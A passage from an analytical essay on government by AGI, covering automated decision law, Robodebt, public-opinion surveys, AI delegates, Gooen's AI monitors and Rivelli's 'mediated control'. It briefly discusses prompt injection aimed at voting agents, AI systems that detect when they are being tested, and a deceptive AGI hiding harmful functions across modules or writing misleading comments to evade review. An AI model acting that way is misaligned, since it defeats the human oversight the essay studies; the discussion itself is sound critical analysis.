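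Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already use automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have considered whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. A letter from the official handling the case would pass this test, but a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. The tax office could not have disowned a mistyped letter that the official had dictated and signed without checking, and Kerr saw no difference when the error came from a template. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

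Kerr's argument is stronger where automation is routine. Here the requirement of human thought let the agency go back on its own letter, even though it sounds like a protection for citizens. If an AGI approved the warehouse worker's claim, he might sign a lease relying on that approval, then be told that the claim had never been approved because no official had considered it.

The case leaves open whether computers can make decisions. The template had not made any decision, and the majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. The majority also had no reason to consider whether an AGI's reasoning could count as a mental process. Parliament can also authorise automated decisions by statute, as it had already done for the registration of business names.

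In Australia, a system now needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The country has no general bar on automating discretion, but the Office's *Automated decision making* (2025) warns that Senate committees will scrutinise bills that allow it. One concern is that a program may apply fixed criteria to cases that a person should judge on their merits.

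iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July that a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defined these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. A statute can therefore supply by definition the mental process that was missing in Pintarich's case. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated decisions would become harder to review. The government agreed to further changes, set out in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), and the bill passed on 19 August, according to the department's *Introduction into parliament* (2026).

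### The case for regulating by robot

The German, European and Canadian rules concern decisions about particular people or businesses. They would not stop an AGI from drafting the regulations that officials apply, setting a budget or directing an army, although constitutions usually specify who may do these things. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr consider both individual decisions and regulations in "Regulating by Robot" (2017), and conclude that machine learning can fit comfortably within US constitutional and administrative law.

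Coglianese and Lehr's argument about delegation starts from the rule that Congress may let an agency make regulations only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court stated this test in 1928, and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down statutes for failing it. It has accepted instructions as loose as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest". A machine learning system needs a mathematically stated objective, such as minimising the number of claims it misclassifies, so officials who write that objective give the system a more exact instruction than Congress often gives them. Courts are also wary of giving public power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit, but Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no interests of its own.

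Due process requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Coglianese and Lehr think accurate algorithms can do well on this test. Suppose caseworkers get 8 claims in 100 wrong and a system gets 5 wrong. If a hearing costs $600 per claim and would reduce the system's errors from 5 to 4, the government would spend $60,000 to prevent one mistake. A judge could reasonably decide the system was fair enough without a hearing for everyone, especially if claimants could see its error rate and challenge it.

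The due process argument applies fairly well to an AGI, provided that somebody independent can measure its errors. Errors are easy to measure for the savings test but hard to measure for "substantially limits", because people must first agree on the right answer. Fair procedure also requires more than accuracy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron's warning that automated agencies may stop giving comprehensible reasons, consulting the public or keeping records that a court can review.

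The delegation argument depends on officials setting the objective. An agency would probably instruct an AGI in ordinary language, perhaps by telling it to apply the disability statute. That instruction would be no more exact than the statute, so the AGI would have to interpret the statute. This does not defeat the argument, because human officials interpret statutes too, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge could correct the AGI's interpretation as she would an official's, but only in the few cases that reach her.

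The argument is much harder to save if the AGI sets its own objectives. Suppose that it decides how many disabled people the agency may wrongly refuse in order to prevent one wrongful payment. The AGI was the officials' instrument because they made that choice, and now they have left it to the AGI. A defender could reply that Congress might tell the AGI to serve the public interest, since that instruction was enough for the broadcasting regulator. This might satisfy the test as courts have applied it, but the regulator's members were people whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. The Constitution also requires that officers who exercise significant authority be appointed, and it is doubtful that anybody could appoint software. A court also could not assume that an AGI has no interests of its own, since a misaligned one might pursue goals that nobody gave it.

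Coglianese and Lehr wrote about the machine learning of their time, so this is more a limit on how far others can extend their argument than a mistake in it. Their argument applies to a system that pursues an objective officials chose, and it gives little support to a system that governs.

### Robodebt and the people in charge

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly a government can fail even when people hold every office. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme used automation to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. It relied mainly on income averaging, which takes a person's annual income from tax records and spreads it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging over 26 fortnights gives $500 a fortnight, so she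 would appear to have hidden $500 in every fortnight she was paid benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government would send her a debt notice.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly $2,000 each. In July 2023, a Royal Commission found that the automated averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

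The arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to check, and people did. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be consistent with the legislation. From 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against debts that relied on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to a higher forum. Claimants who won escaped their debts, but the scheme continued against everyone else. In Bovens's terms, forums could ask questions and pass judgement, but for years their judgements had no consequences for the scheme.

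The Public Service Commissioner took until 2024 to find that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, and could not penalise those who had left. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another $475 million, which taxpayers will fund.

The Royal Commission could work out what had happened because officials had sent emails and could be made to testify about them. If an AGI had designed and run the scheme, the commissioner might have had to rely on the AGI's own account. A defender of government by AGI could fairly say that a competent system would have rejected averaging from the start. Perhaps it would have, unless ministers who wanted savings had told it to proceed.

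Australia still lacks the general legal framework for automation that the commission recommended, although the Attorney-General's Department has consulted on one in *Use of automated decision-making by government*. On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own version, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

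### Deciding and answering

A rule that a person must decide is different from a rule that a person must answer for the decision. Under the first, a decision is invalid if no person made it, even if it was correct. Under the second, software may decide, but someone must explain the decision, correct any mistakes and bear the consequences, even if she never saw it. A ship's captain, for example, answers for a collision that happens while she is asleep. The judges in *Pintarich* disagreed along similar lines. The majority found no decision because no official had reached one, while Kerr would have held the tax office to what it had sent.

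Canada's directive uses both rules. A senior official answers for every system, and from level III a person must also make the decision. Robodebt shows why the second rule cannot replace the first, since a government with many human decision-makers may still have nobody who has to answer in time.

Of the two rules, only the one requiring a person to decide excludes government by AGI in law. Its weakness is that an official could comply by signing 10,000 decisions a day, spending about three seconds on each. A person may also take part without having any power over the decision. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected the information for Australia's aged care assessments, but a computer tool classifies each applicant's level of support, and iTnews reports that assessors cannot override it. By July the Senate had passed a bill to change this, but the lower house had not.

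A law can make an official answer for decisions even if she does not read each file. This could also make her cautious about giving an AGI power, because she would suffer for its mistakes. How cautious she is depends on how many mistakes come to light. Suppose an agency saves $50 million by automating a million decisions, and 2 percent of them are wrongful refusals that cost claimants $5,000 each, or $100 million in total. If a tenth of these 20,000 people appeal and win compensation for their losses, the agency pays $10 million and is still $40 million better off. It would have a financial reason to keep officials only if it had to compensate more than half of the 20,000.

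People also need to know when a computer was involved in a decision. IDM reports that in October 2025 only 4 of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed that they did so. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to describe significant automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*.

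Both rules assume that people with authority over the system can still enforce them. A court can annul an AGI's refusal of a disability claim, and a minister can discipline the official responsible for the decision. If an AGI held all executive power, that official would be its subordinate, and courts would depend on the AGI to carry out their judgments.

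## What citizens accept: a delegation experiment and AI candidates

A government that handed power to an AGI against most people's wishes might struggle to keep it there, though public acceptance would not give the AGI the right to rule. Nobody has lived under an AGI, so the nearest evidence of what people would accept comes from surveys about weaker or imaginary systems and from a few elections in which a candidate promised to follow a chatbot.

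### An experiment on delegation

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat a public agency's use of AI as delegation, with the public as the ultimate principal. The economic model of the fishing ministers showed when delegating leads to better decisions. Wuttke and his co-authors want to know how it affects the people on whose behalf the agency decides. Software has no motives in their account, but its results can still drift from what the principal wanted because of biased training data or a badly defined objective. Capability asymmetry makes such drift harder to catch. From this they derive three risks:

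- **Assessability.** Nobody can tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency.** The agency loses the staff and skills it would need to take the work back.
- **Contestability.** People have no practical way to challenge a decision.

They expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which an agency automates routine work, people like the faster service, automation spreads, and the risks become obvious only after that.

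To test this, they recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the online panel Prolific, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short descriptions of how government handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail. For each description, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. People do the work in the first version, while AI does it faster and more consistently in the second. The other three repeat the second and add a paragraph about one of the risks. Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements measured trust, such as whether one can trust the government "to make quick and good decisions". Two measured loss of control, such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

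| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

AI that worked well raised trust by half a point but left people feeling somewhat less in control. Reading a single paragraph about a risk then lowered trust by about twice as much as the benefits had raised it. After reading about one of the risks, 65.6 to 70.5 percent of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

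Wuttke and colleagues describe the effects as robust in all three fields, but the results are weaker for welfare, where the paragraphs on dependency and contestability lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, which could be due to chance. The paper also gives 45.4 percent both for the share who felt a loss of control when people did the work and for the share who then wanted more AI. One of these figures may be an error, but the averages in the table do not depend on it.

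A bigger problem is that the versions differ in more than who does the work. The human tax office is slow and makes careless mistakes, so some of the gain in trust may come from comparing good service with bad. The risk paragraphs describe failures that have already happened. In one, officials approve most tax assessments without reading them, and citizens have to sue before a person will look at an objection. People would probably lose trust in any office that worked like this. No version describes a human agency that is equally hard to challenge, so the experiment shows that people dislike unaccountable government, but not how much worse AI makes it. The smaller loss of control in the benefits version is better evidence about AI itself, because nothing goes wrong in that version.

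### From tax software to AGI

The systems in the experiment check forms, apply eligibility rules and score the risk of releasing a defendant, and none makes policy. Still, the tax officials who approve assessments without reading them are in much the same position as the official who signs 10,000 AI decisions a day.

An AGI might offer much more than a quicker refund, and people might accept a greater loss of control in return. Its fluent explanations might also make its decisions seem easier to assess. Dependency would probably get worse, since an agency with an AGI would have little reason to train people who could take over its work. The experiment gives some reason to expect that people will notice a loss of control even when services improve, but its results can't be used to predict how strongly they would react to an AGI.

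Participants also finished the whole survey in a median of 6.5 minutes, while citizens living under the system would have years to get used to it or grow angry with it.

Wuttke and colleagues advise governments to be open about the risks and how they are dealing with them. This is good advice, but their results suggest that openness about an unsolved problem would reduce trust in a government, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. General reassurance may not help much either, since *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a finding that general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust, and that existing trust in government and worries about privacy predicted it better. A useful next experiment would add a version in which the agency has fixed the problem, for instance by guaranteeing that a person with enough time hears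 every appeal. If trust recovered, that would mean people object to bad safeguards more than to AI.

### What the surveys asked

Some polls seem to show that much of the public would welcome rule by AI. In 2019 IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported on a survey in eight countries, which had 2,576 respondents according to Gudiño-Rosero (2026) in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Two years later IE University announced that half of Europeans wanted to replace national MPs with robots. According to Pérez-Ortiz's paraphrase in *Will AI replace policymakers*, the later survey asked whether people would reduce the number of MPs and give those seats to an algorithm with access to their data.

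The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, runs international online surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, many more respondents thought AI could make good decisions than wanted it to make them.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Are you in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of" your country? | 25% in favour |
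| IE University, 2021 | Should there be fewer MPs, with an algorithm taking their seats? (paraphrase) | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? (paraphrase) | 36.6% agreed |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | How would you most like community decisions to be handled? (paraphrase) | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them |

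The rise from 25 to 51 percent does not show that support doubled in two years, because the second survey covered 11 countries and its question combined two proposals. Someone who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without caring much about the algorithm, and the remaining MPs might still outvote it. Opinion also varied widely by country. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69 percent of people in the UK opposed the idea, as did 56 percent in the Netherlands and 54 percent in Germany.

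Diego Rubio, who directed the university's research centre, told TechCentral that the 2019 result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. If so, some people who supported AI might have supported any alternative. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which people were more willing to give AI a say in technical matters but still preferred human experts. More than 60 percent of participants approved of a model in which AI had a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians had the rest.

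The belief that AI could decide better has been fairly stable. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38 percent held it in the fourth round of the Global Dialogues, in 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of that year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), gives 58 percent for a comparison with "local elected representatives", but it does not explain the difference, so the higher figure is hard to rely on. It also reports that 28 percent, a large minority for such a drastic proposal, thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

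Even if everyone who wanted an AI to decide for them was among the 36.6 percent who thought it could do better, about nine in ten of that group did not choose it. They seem to draw Estlund's distinction between being right and being in charge. The ninth round tested this more directly by asking people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. 70.6 percent still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many agreed that humans should decide because humans have to live with the result.

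The 3.7 percent who wanted an AI to decide for them is easy to misread, because only 8.4 percent wanted another human to do so. Among the people who would let somebody else decide, about 31 percent preferred the AI, which is close to the 36.6 percent who thought it could do better than politicians. Nearly half of respondents wanted to make the decision themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues, which a town meeting can allow but a national government rarely does.

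The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Two thirds were under 35, and all had reliable internet access, so the project warns against treating the results as a representative poll. The questions also leave out who would supply the AI. In earlier rounds, 36.9 percent of people distrusted AI companies but only 15.5 percent distrusted AI chatbots, according to Agnew, the project's research director. Support might well be lower if the question named the company that built the system.

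### A human on the ballot

Only people can stand for office in Wyoming or the United Kingdom, so supporters of AI government there have used human candidates who promise to follow a system's decisions. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to let a chatbot called VIC ("virtual integrated citizen") run the city. In that year's British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in the constituency of Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Residents could talk to an AI version of him, and he promised to vote in parliament as they directed through it.

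A candidate who promises to follow a chatbot's decisions has the same legal status as any other. If he wins, he holds the office, signs the documents and is responsible for them. He can also ignore the chatbot, because no court would make him keep his promise. VIC would have had much of a mayor's power but no title, unlike Albania's Diella, which was called a minister but did not hold the office. Voters would know whom to remove if the chatbot made a terrible decision, but the only person they could punish would be the mayor, who had followed it as he promised.

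The AI's supplier would also have power over the office. During Miller's campaign, OpenAI cut off his access to ChatGPT, on which VIC ran, saying he had broken its rules against using the service to persuade voters. The company may have been right, but if a city depended on such a system, the supplier could remove its decision-maker without a vote.

Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes in the August primary, about 3 percent. Endacott came last in Brighton Pavilion with 179 votes, or 0.3 percent. Gudiño-Rosero reports that a candidate who promised an "AI mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 but 516 in 2022.

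These totals are tiny compared with the survey results, but they don't show that voters reject AI in principle. Little-known candidates without a party usually do badly, and nobody had shown that these chatbots could govern well. Tama is a little more informative because voters there had a similar choice twice, although the other candidates and the issues may have changed. Survey respondents can imagine an ideal AI and approve of it without consequences, whereas voters have to choose a particular chatbot and the person who comes with it. No candidate has yet offered a system that clearly outperforms officials, so these elections are weak evidence of how voters would treat an AGI.

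### A delegate for every citizen

Many people want to decide for themselves but have no time to study every bill. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving each citizen a personal AI agent as a political delegate. The citizen would train the agent on her opinions, moral intuitions and spending priorities. It would read each proposed law and vote as she would want, and she could limit its freedom or take over at any time. Together, the agents would replace elected representatives as lawmakers.

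The physicist César Hidalgo proposed a similar idea, "augmented democracy", in 2018, and Bullock and colleagues' digital twins are another version. The measured accuracy is well below the 99 percent they had in mind.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political views. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also did better than assuming that people always prefer their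 own side's policies.

At that rate, an agent that cast 100 votes for a citizen would get about 23 wrong. But the models had no information about the choices of the people whose answers they predicted, so this was not really a test of a personal delegate. An agent that had talked politics with its owner for years should do better, and so should models newer than the small ones in the study. A fair benchmark would also be below 100 percent, since people do not always repeat their own choices.

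The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75 percent.

All six models, however, predicted left-leaning participants better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Such uneven errors can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 45 percent of citizens support a bill and 55 percent oppose it, and the agents vote correctly for 85 percent of the supporters but only 65 percent of the opponents. The agents are right 74 percent of the time overall, which is close to the measured rate. Yet the bill passes with 57.5 percent of the vote (38.25 from supporters and 19.25 from opponents whose agents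 got it wrong), even though most citizens oppose it.

Lavi assumes that engineers will solve errors and bias, and considers the problems that would remain. An agent that knows how its owner would vote on everything threatens the secret ballot. She replies that armies and banks protect their secrets, and that people now care less about political privacy. The second reply is weak, because the secret ballot also protects people from employers or relatives who want to control their vote. Her greatest worry is that the leaders who set up the system would have to give up their own power. She admits this is almost paradoxical, but argues that a slight chance of success is better than none. Her argument leaves out the possibility that leaders build the system and keep control of it, which could be worse than never building it.

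Whether the delegates would restore citizens' control depends on how closely citizens could check them. A citizen who spent ten minutes reviewing each of 300 votes a year would need 50 hours. If she rarely checks, the important choices are left to whoever decides how the agent learns her views, which news it reads and what it does when unsure. One software update could shift millions of votes. Gudiño and colleagues think competition between suppliers reduces this danger, because people could switch. Switching would help people who could tell whether an agent was faithful to their views or merely agreeable.

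Outsiders could also interfere. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which someone writes a text to change the behaviour of an AI system that reads it. He finds that AI systems that help groups deliberate are vulnerable to it, and tests ways to make models more resistant. The drafters of a bill, for example, might word it to sway the agents that would vote on it.

The three risks Wuttke and his co-authors identified would therefore apply to the delegates too. A citizen might not know why her delegate voted as it did, might lose the habit of following politics, and could not undo a law passed with its vote. She would still have more control than a claimant facing an agency's software, because she could instruct the delegate or dismiss it. But few people seem to want even this much delegation. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 26.6 percent of respondents would let an AI represent their arguments,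 and only 9.5 percent would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place.

Lavi's delegates would also vote only on laws. The warehouse worker's agent could help pass a more generous disability statute, but another system would still decide what "substantially limits" means in his case. To check an AGI that held executive power, the delegates would need access to its records and the right to reverse its decisions, and citizens would then be relying on one set of AI systems to control another.

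## Proposals that use AI in government but exclude rule by AGI

Some writers want governments to rely far more on AI but would not let an AGI rule. Gooen (2024), in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wants AI systems to monitor and advise leaders. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, would let an AGI write the programs that run critical services, but not run the services itself. Both have to explain why a system capable of this work should have no further authority, and whether it would gain more anyway.

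### Monitors for leaders

A few people in government and business make decisions that affect everyone else, and Gooen thinks many of them decide badly. He cites recent board failures at OpenAI and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In his view, decades of research on organisations have done little to improve government leaders, and better voting systems will not make much difference in the next 20 years. He thinks AI is the only tool improving fast enough to help.

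In Gooen's proposal, AI would advise leaders on strategy, watch them for misconduct and help organisations negotiate with one another. Most politicians would not let an inspector follow them all day, but they might accept an AI monitor that reported only serious problems and kept the rest private. Human evaluators would check that the monitor was reliable without seeing the most sensitive material. Gooen hopes this will ease the old problem that whoever oversees leaders also needs oversight.

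Gooen wants results that people could not achieve alone, such as 99.99 percent reliability in avoiding bribery and deliberate deception. He doubts that human oversight could get a team of 20 people to that level. He does not say whether the figure applies per year, per decision or per attempted bribe, and the standard would be much stricter on some readings than on others. If it means the chance that the whole team stays honest for a year, each member could have at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of misconduct in that year.

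One of his mechanisms requires both a person and an AI system to authorise sensitive actions. He reasons that people and AI fail in different ways, so few tricks would fool both. Suppose an official approves 1 improper payment in 100 by mistake, and an AI check does the same. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 improper payment in 10,000 gets past both, which gives the 99.99 percent he wants. But if the official signs without looking nine times in ten when the AI has approved a payment, about 1 improper payment in 111 gets through, which is hardly better than a single check.

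Joint authorisation also gives AI more power than the rest of the plan suggests. Gooen describes heavily restricted systems that monitor communications and flag possible misconduct "without giving them any executive powers", leaving people to decide what to do. But if the law requires an AI's approval for a payment, an appointment or a military order, the AI can veto it. If that AI were an AGI, joint authorisation would amount to shared rule over the actions it covered. A government could let a court override the AI, but then anyone who could influence the court could bypass the check.

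The plan also includes performance standards that rise over time. Governments would first set strict rules for AI companies and let them develop only limited systems. A company that wanted to build a more powerful system would first have to show that it governed itself well, which would give it a reason to invent better monitoring tools. Regulators and auditors would adopt some of these tools, review the results and revise the standards before the next round. Gooen admits that governments may be very unlikely to adopt this approach, and that the first standards might be impossible to meet with current technology.

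High standards also take many tests to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a company fails fewer than 1 test in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. For 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000. The tests would have to resemble real temptations, such as bribes, and the auditor would learn little if the people or systems could tell they were being tested. Gooen's proposal for independent auditors with an adversarial mandate is sensible, but even they would struggle to stage 300,000 convincing tests.

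### Gooen's objections and his critics

Gooen considers three objections. The first is that people who fear an AI takeover should not put AI in positions of power. He agrees that replacing human leaders with an untested AGI would be reckless, but argues that many other AI systems could help a government without being able to seek power or improve themselves. He would start with limited, transparent systems and extend their role as confidence in them grew. He adds that a truly dangerous AI might gain power wherever people first deployed it.

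The point about limited systems is a good answer for the tools that governments use today. The last point is weaker, because even if a dangerous AI could gain power from anywhere, it could do so more easily with access to leaders' messages and to officials who were used to taking its advice. Because of the word "untested", Gooen's reply also gives no reason to exclude an AGI that has passed its tests.

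The second objection is that AI agents dealing with one another could make government too complex for anyone to understand. Gooen accepts the danger and wants heavy investment in interpretability. He still expects government to become more predictable overall, since individual leaders now make important decisions with nobody checking their biases. He compares AI with standard units of measurement and building codes, which made essential systems more reliable. But builders and inspectors can read a building code, so the comparison is a better argument for clear published rules than for AI judgement.

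The third is that people might trust the tools too much and stop paying attention. Gooen proposes being clear about the tools' limitations, and he says that whether the benefits outweigh the harms is an empirical question. A warning may have little effect on an official who has seen the system be right every day for a year.

One reader of the post suggested that democracy may depend partly on leaders needing thousands of bureaucrats to carry out their policies. Gooen answered that small organisations often behave better than large ones, but that he wanted to assist existing institutions, not dismantle them, and would welcome more people in government. He does not recommend replacing top executives with AI "anytime soon", and is unsure whether that would ever be necessary. His exclusion of rule by AGI is therefore provisional, because replacement might seem necessary if a government were bad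 enough and an AGI reliable enough, and he offers no principle that would forbid it.

Another reader pointed out that politicians tell minor lies to broker compromises. A monitor that exposed a president's harmless lie to a foreign leader might ruin an agreement, and the human evaluators could not tell whether the lie was harmless without seeing classified information. Gooen hopes for much less lying overall and would choose carefully where to use monitors. Someone must still decide which lies to report. If the monitor decides, it has discretion over who is investigated, even though it cannot punish anyone.

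A third reader feared that corrupt officials would hide behind a "fair algorithm" secretly trained to favour them. Gooen replied that people are often black boxes too, and that a language model could write reliable code to a formal specification instead of making decisions itself. Rivelli's proposal centres on this use of language models.

### An AGI that writes the rules

Rivelli argues that societies already control human unreliability with fixed procedures. Surgeons, pilots and nuclear plant operators, for example, follow checklists because people get tired, forget things and misjudge risks. He describes the brain as a system that guesses at the world from noisy and incomplete information. Large language models, which he treats as the leading path to AGI, also work with probabilities. They calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is and choose partly at random, so the same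 question can get different answers. This helps make them creative, but they also produce confident-sounding falsehoods. He argues that it would be paradoxical to take critical systems from unreliable humans and give them to another unreliable mind. He fears "whimsical" government, in which decisions seem reasonable until one is arbitrary and nobody can explain why.

His alternative, "mediated control", keeps the AGI's creativity and removes its power to act:

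1. The AGI works as a "meta-programmer". It designs algorithms for particular problems, and general methods for producing such algorithms.
2. Engineers and other experts test its work, review it and send it back for changes.
3. People decide whether and how to use the result, ideally through an elected body or a referendum.
4. Ordinary computers run the algorithm. Where that isn't possible, officials follow it exactly, as "human computers".

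In the warehouse worker's case, the AGI would write a program for deciding disability claims, and parliament would adopt it. The program would then decide his claim without the AGI ever receiving it.

Rivelli relies too heavily on the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic systems. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. Robodebt's income averaging was deterministic, and it made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers can also make a language model nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most likely text, but that would not let them predict how it will handle a new case. Rivelli notes that language models are deterministic at the lowest level, and that some very simple deterministic programs are unpredictable because the only way to find out what they will do is to run them.

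His better argument is that people can inspect conventional code and establish in advance how it will behave. If they can, that is a strong reason to prefer such code to an AGI's judgement, but whether they can depends on the code the AGI writes.

### Checking the AGI's work

Rivelli asks for programs made of separate modules. The AGI would have to explain each module in comments and relate it to the purpose of the whole system. Engineers would test the modules individually and together, and monitor the program once it was running. For the most critical parts, he wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification.

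A proof can establish far more than testing because it can cover every possible input. Suppose a benefits program uses 40 yes-or-no facts about each claimant. Those facts can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, so even a million tests would cover fewer than one in a million of them. If the AGI had hidden a rule that applied to a single combination, the tests would almost certainly miss it. A proof also doesn't require anyone to trust the AGI, because a separate, much simpler program can check each step.

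But people would have to know what needs proving. A proof that the program never pays anyone with savings above the limit does not show that it pays everyone below the limit who qualifies. And "substantially limits" has no mathematical definition. Somebody would have to replace it with precise conditions, such as being unable to lift ten kilograms or sit for an hour, and choosing those conditions would settle much of the policy. If the AGI proposed the conditions, people would have to judge them as they judge a draft law. They can do this when the specification is short and concerns things they understand. For example, engineers can specify that two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, and if a program is proved to meet that condition, it hardly matters who wrote it.

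Where no such specification exists, people must read the code. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to read a program of a million lines, and the AGI could produce a new version every week. Comments in the code would help only if they were accurate, and a deceptive system could write reassuring ones. It could also divide a harmful function among modules that each looked harmless. Rivelli suggests that experts who are nearly overwhelmed could ask the AGI to explain its solution, but their review would then depend on the system that wrote the code. An AI from another developer would be a better assistant, although it might miss the same things.

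Rivelli acknowledges much of this. He says that complete formal verification of very complex code may be computationally intractable in the near term, and that algorithms for the most complex systems could exceed human comprehension however well the AGI documented them. He calls this a "human comprehension barrier" and accepts that it could bring back the opacity he wants to avoid. People could therefore verify some of an AGI's code, mostly for narrow tasks where they could define success exactly. Governments already automate much of that work without an AGI.

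### Rivelli's replies

Rivelli answers five objections. The first is that an unreliable AGI will write unreliable code. In reply, he relies on the checks already described and claims only that they reduce the risk.

He then concedes that serious safety researchers do not propose direct control by AGI, and that his main example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, does not always call for people to give up control completely. He is arguing against a diffuse enthusiasm that could influence decision-makers. Sætra would have been a better opponent, because he openly defends giving AI the power to enact policy.

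The third objection is that an AGI might deceive people and take control anyway. Rivelli agrees that no framework can rule this out. He would reduce the risk by keeping the AGI's role narrow, having people guide its work, and training it mainly on science and engineering so that it learns less about manipulation. This training would cause a problem for his own plan, because it would leave the AGI poorly prepared to write a program for disability claims. Such a program has to reflect how people work, live with pain and depend on their families. A system with such gaps in its knowledge might not count as an AGI.

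Fixed rules may also be too rigid for problems such as climate change or the world economy, so governments might turn to neural networks and lose the predictability that mediated control was supposed to provide. Rivelli would keep strict rules for the systems where safety matters most. Elsewhere he would consider hybrids with a fixed core and some probabilistic parts under human supervision. He is right to be flexible, but his framework is therefore least useful for the questions that citizens argue about most.

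Finally, Rivelli responds to the possible objection that a society run by algorithms would be a technocratic dystopia. He separates "systems of necessity", such as infrastructure and essential services, from "domains of freedom", such as culture and personal life, which he would shield from too much algorithmic control. He borrows from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished finding efficient means to a given end from reaching a shared understanding about ends. Disability benefits do not fit neatly into either category. They are an essential service, but deciding who counts as too disabled to work also means deciding what citizens owe one another.

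Under mediated control, the AGI does not decide individual cases but has the role of the software designers who, according to Bovens and Zouridis, took over the street-level official's power. Officials who follow its procedures as "human computers" would have no discretion left. The exclusion of rule by AGI therefore depends almost entirely on the third step, in which people choose whether to adopt the AGI's work. Parliament still governs if it can reject a program, demand another or write its own. But if it can only choose among three programs that the AGI has drafted and few members understand, the AGI has already made most of the decision.

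### Three other ways to draw the line

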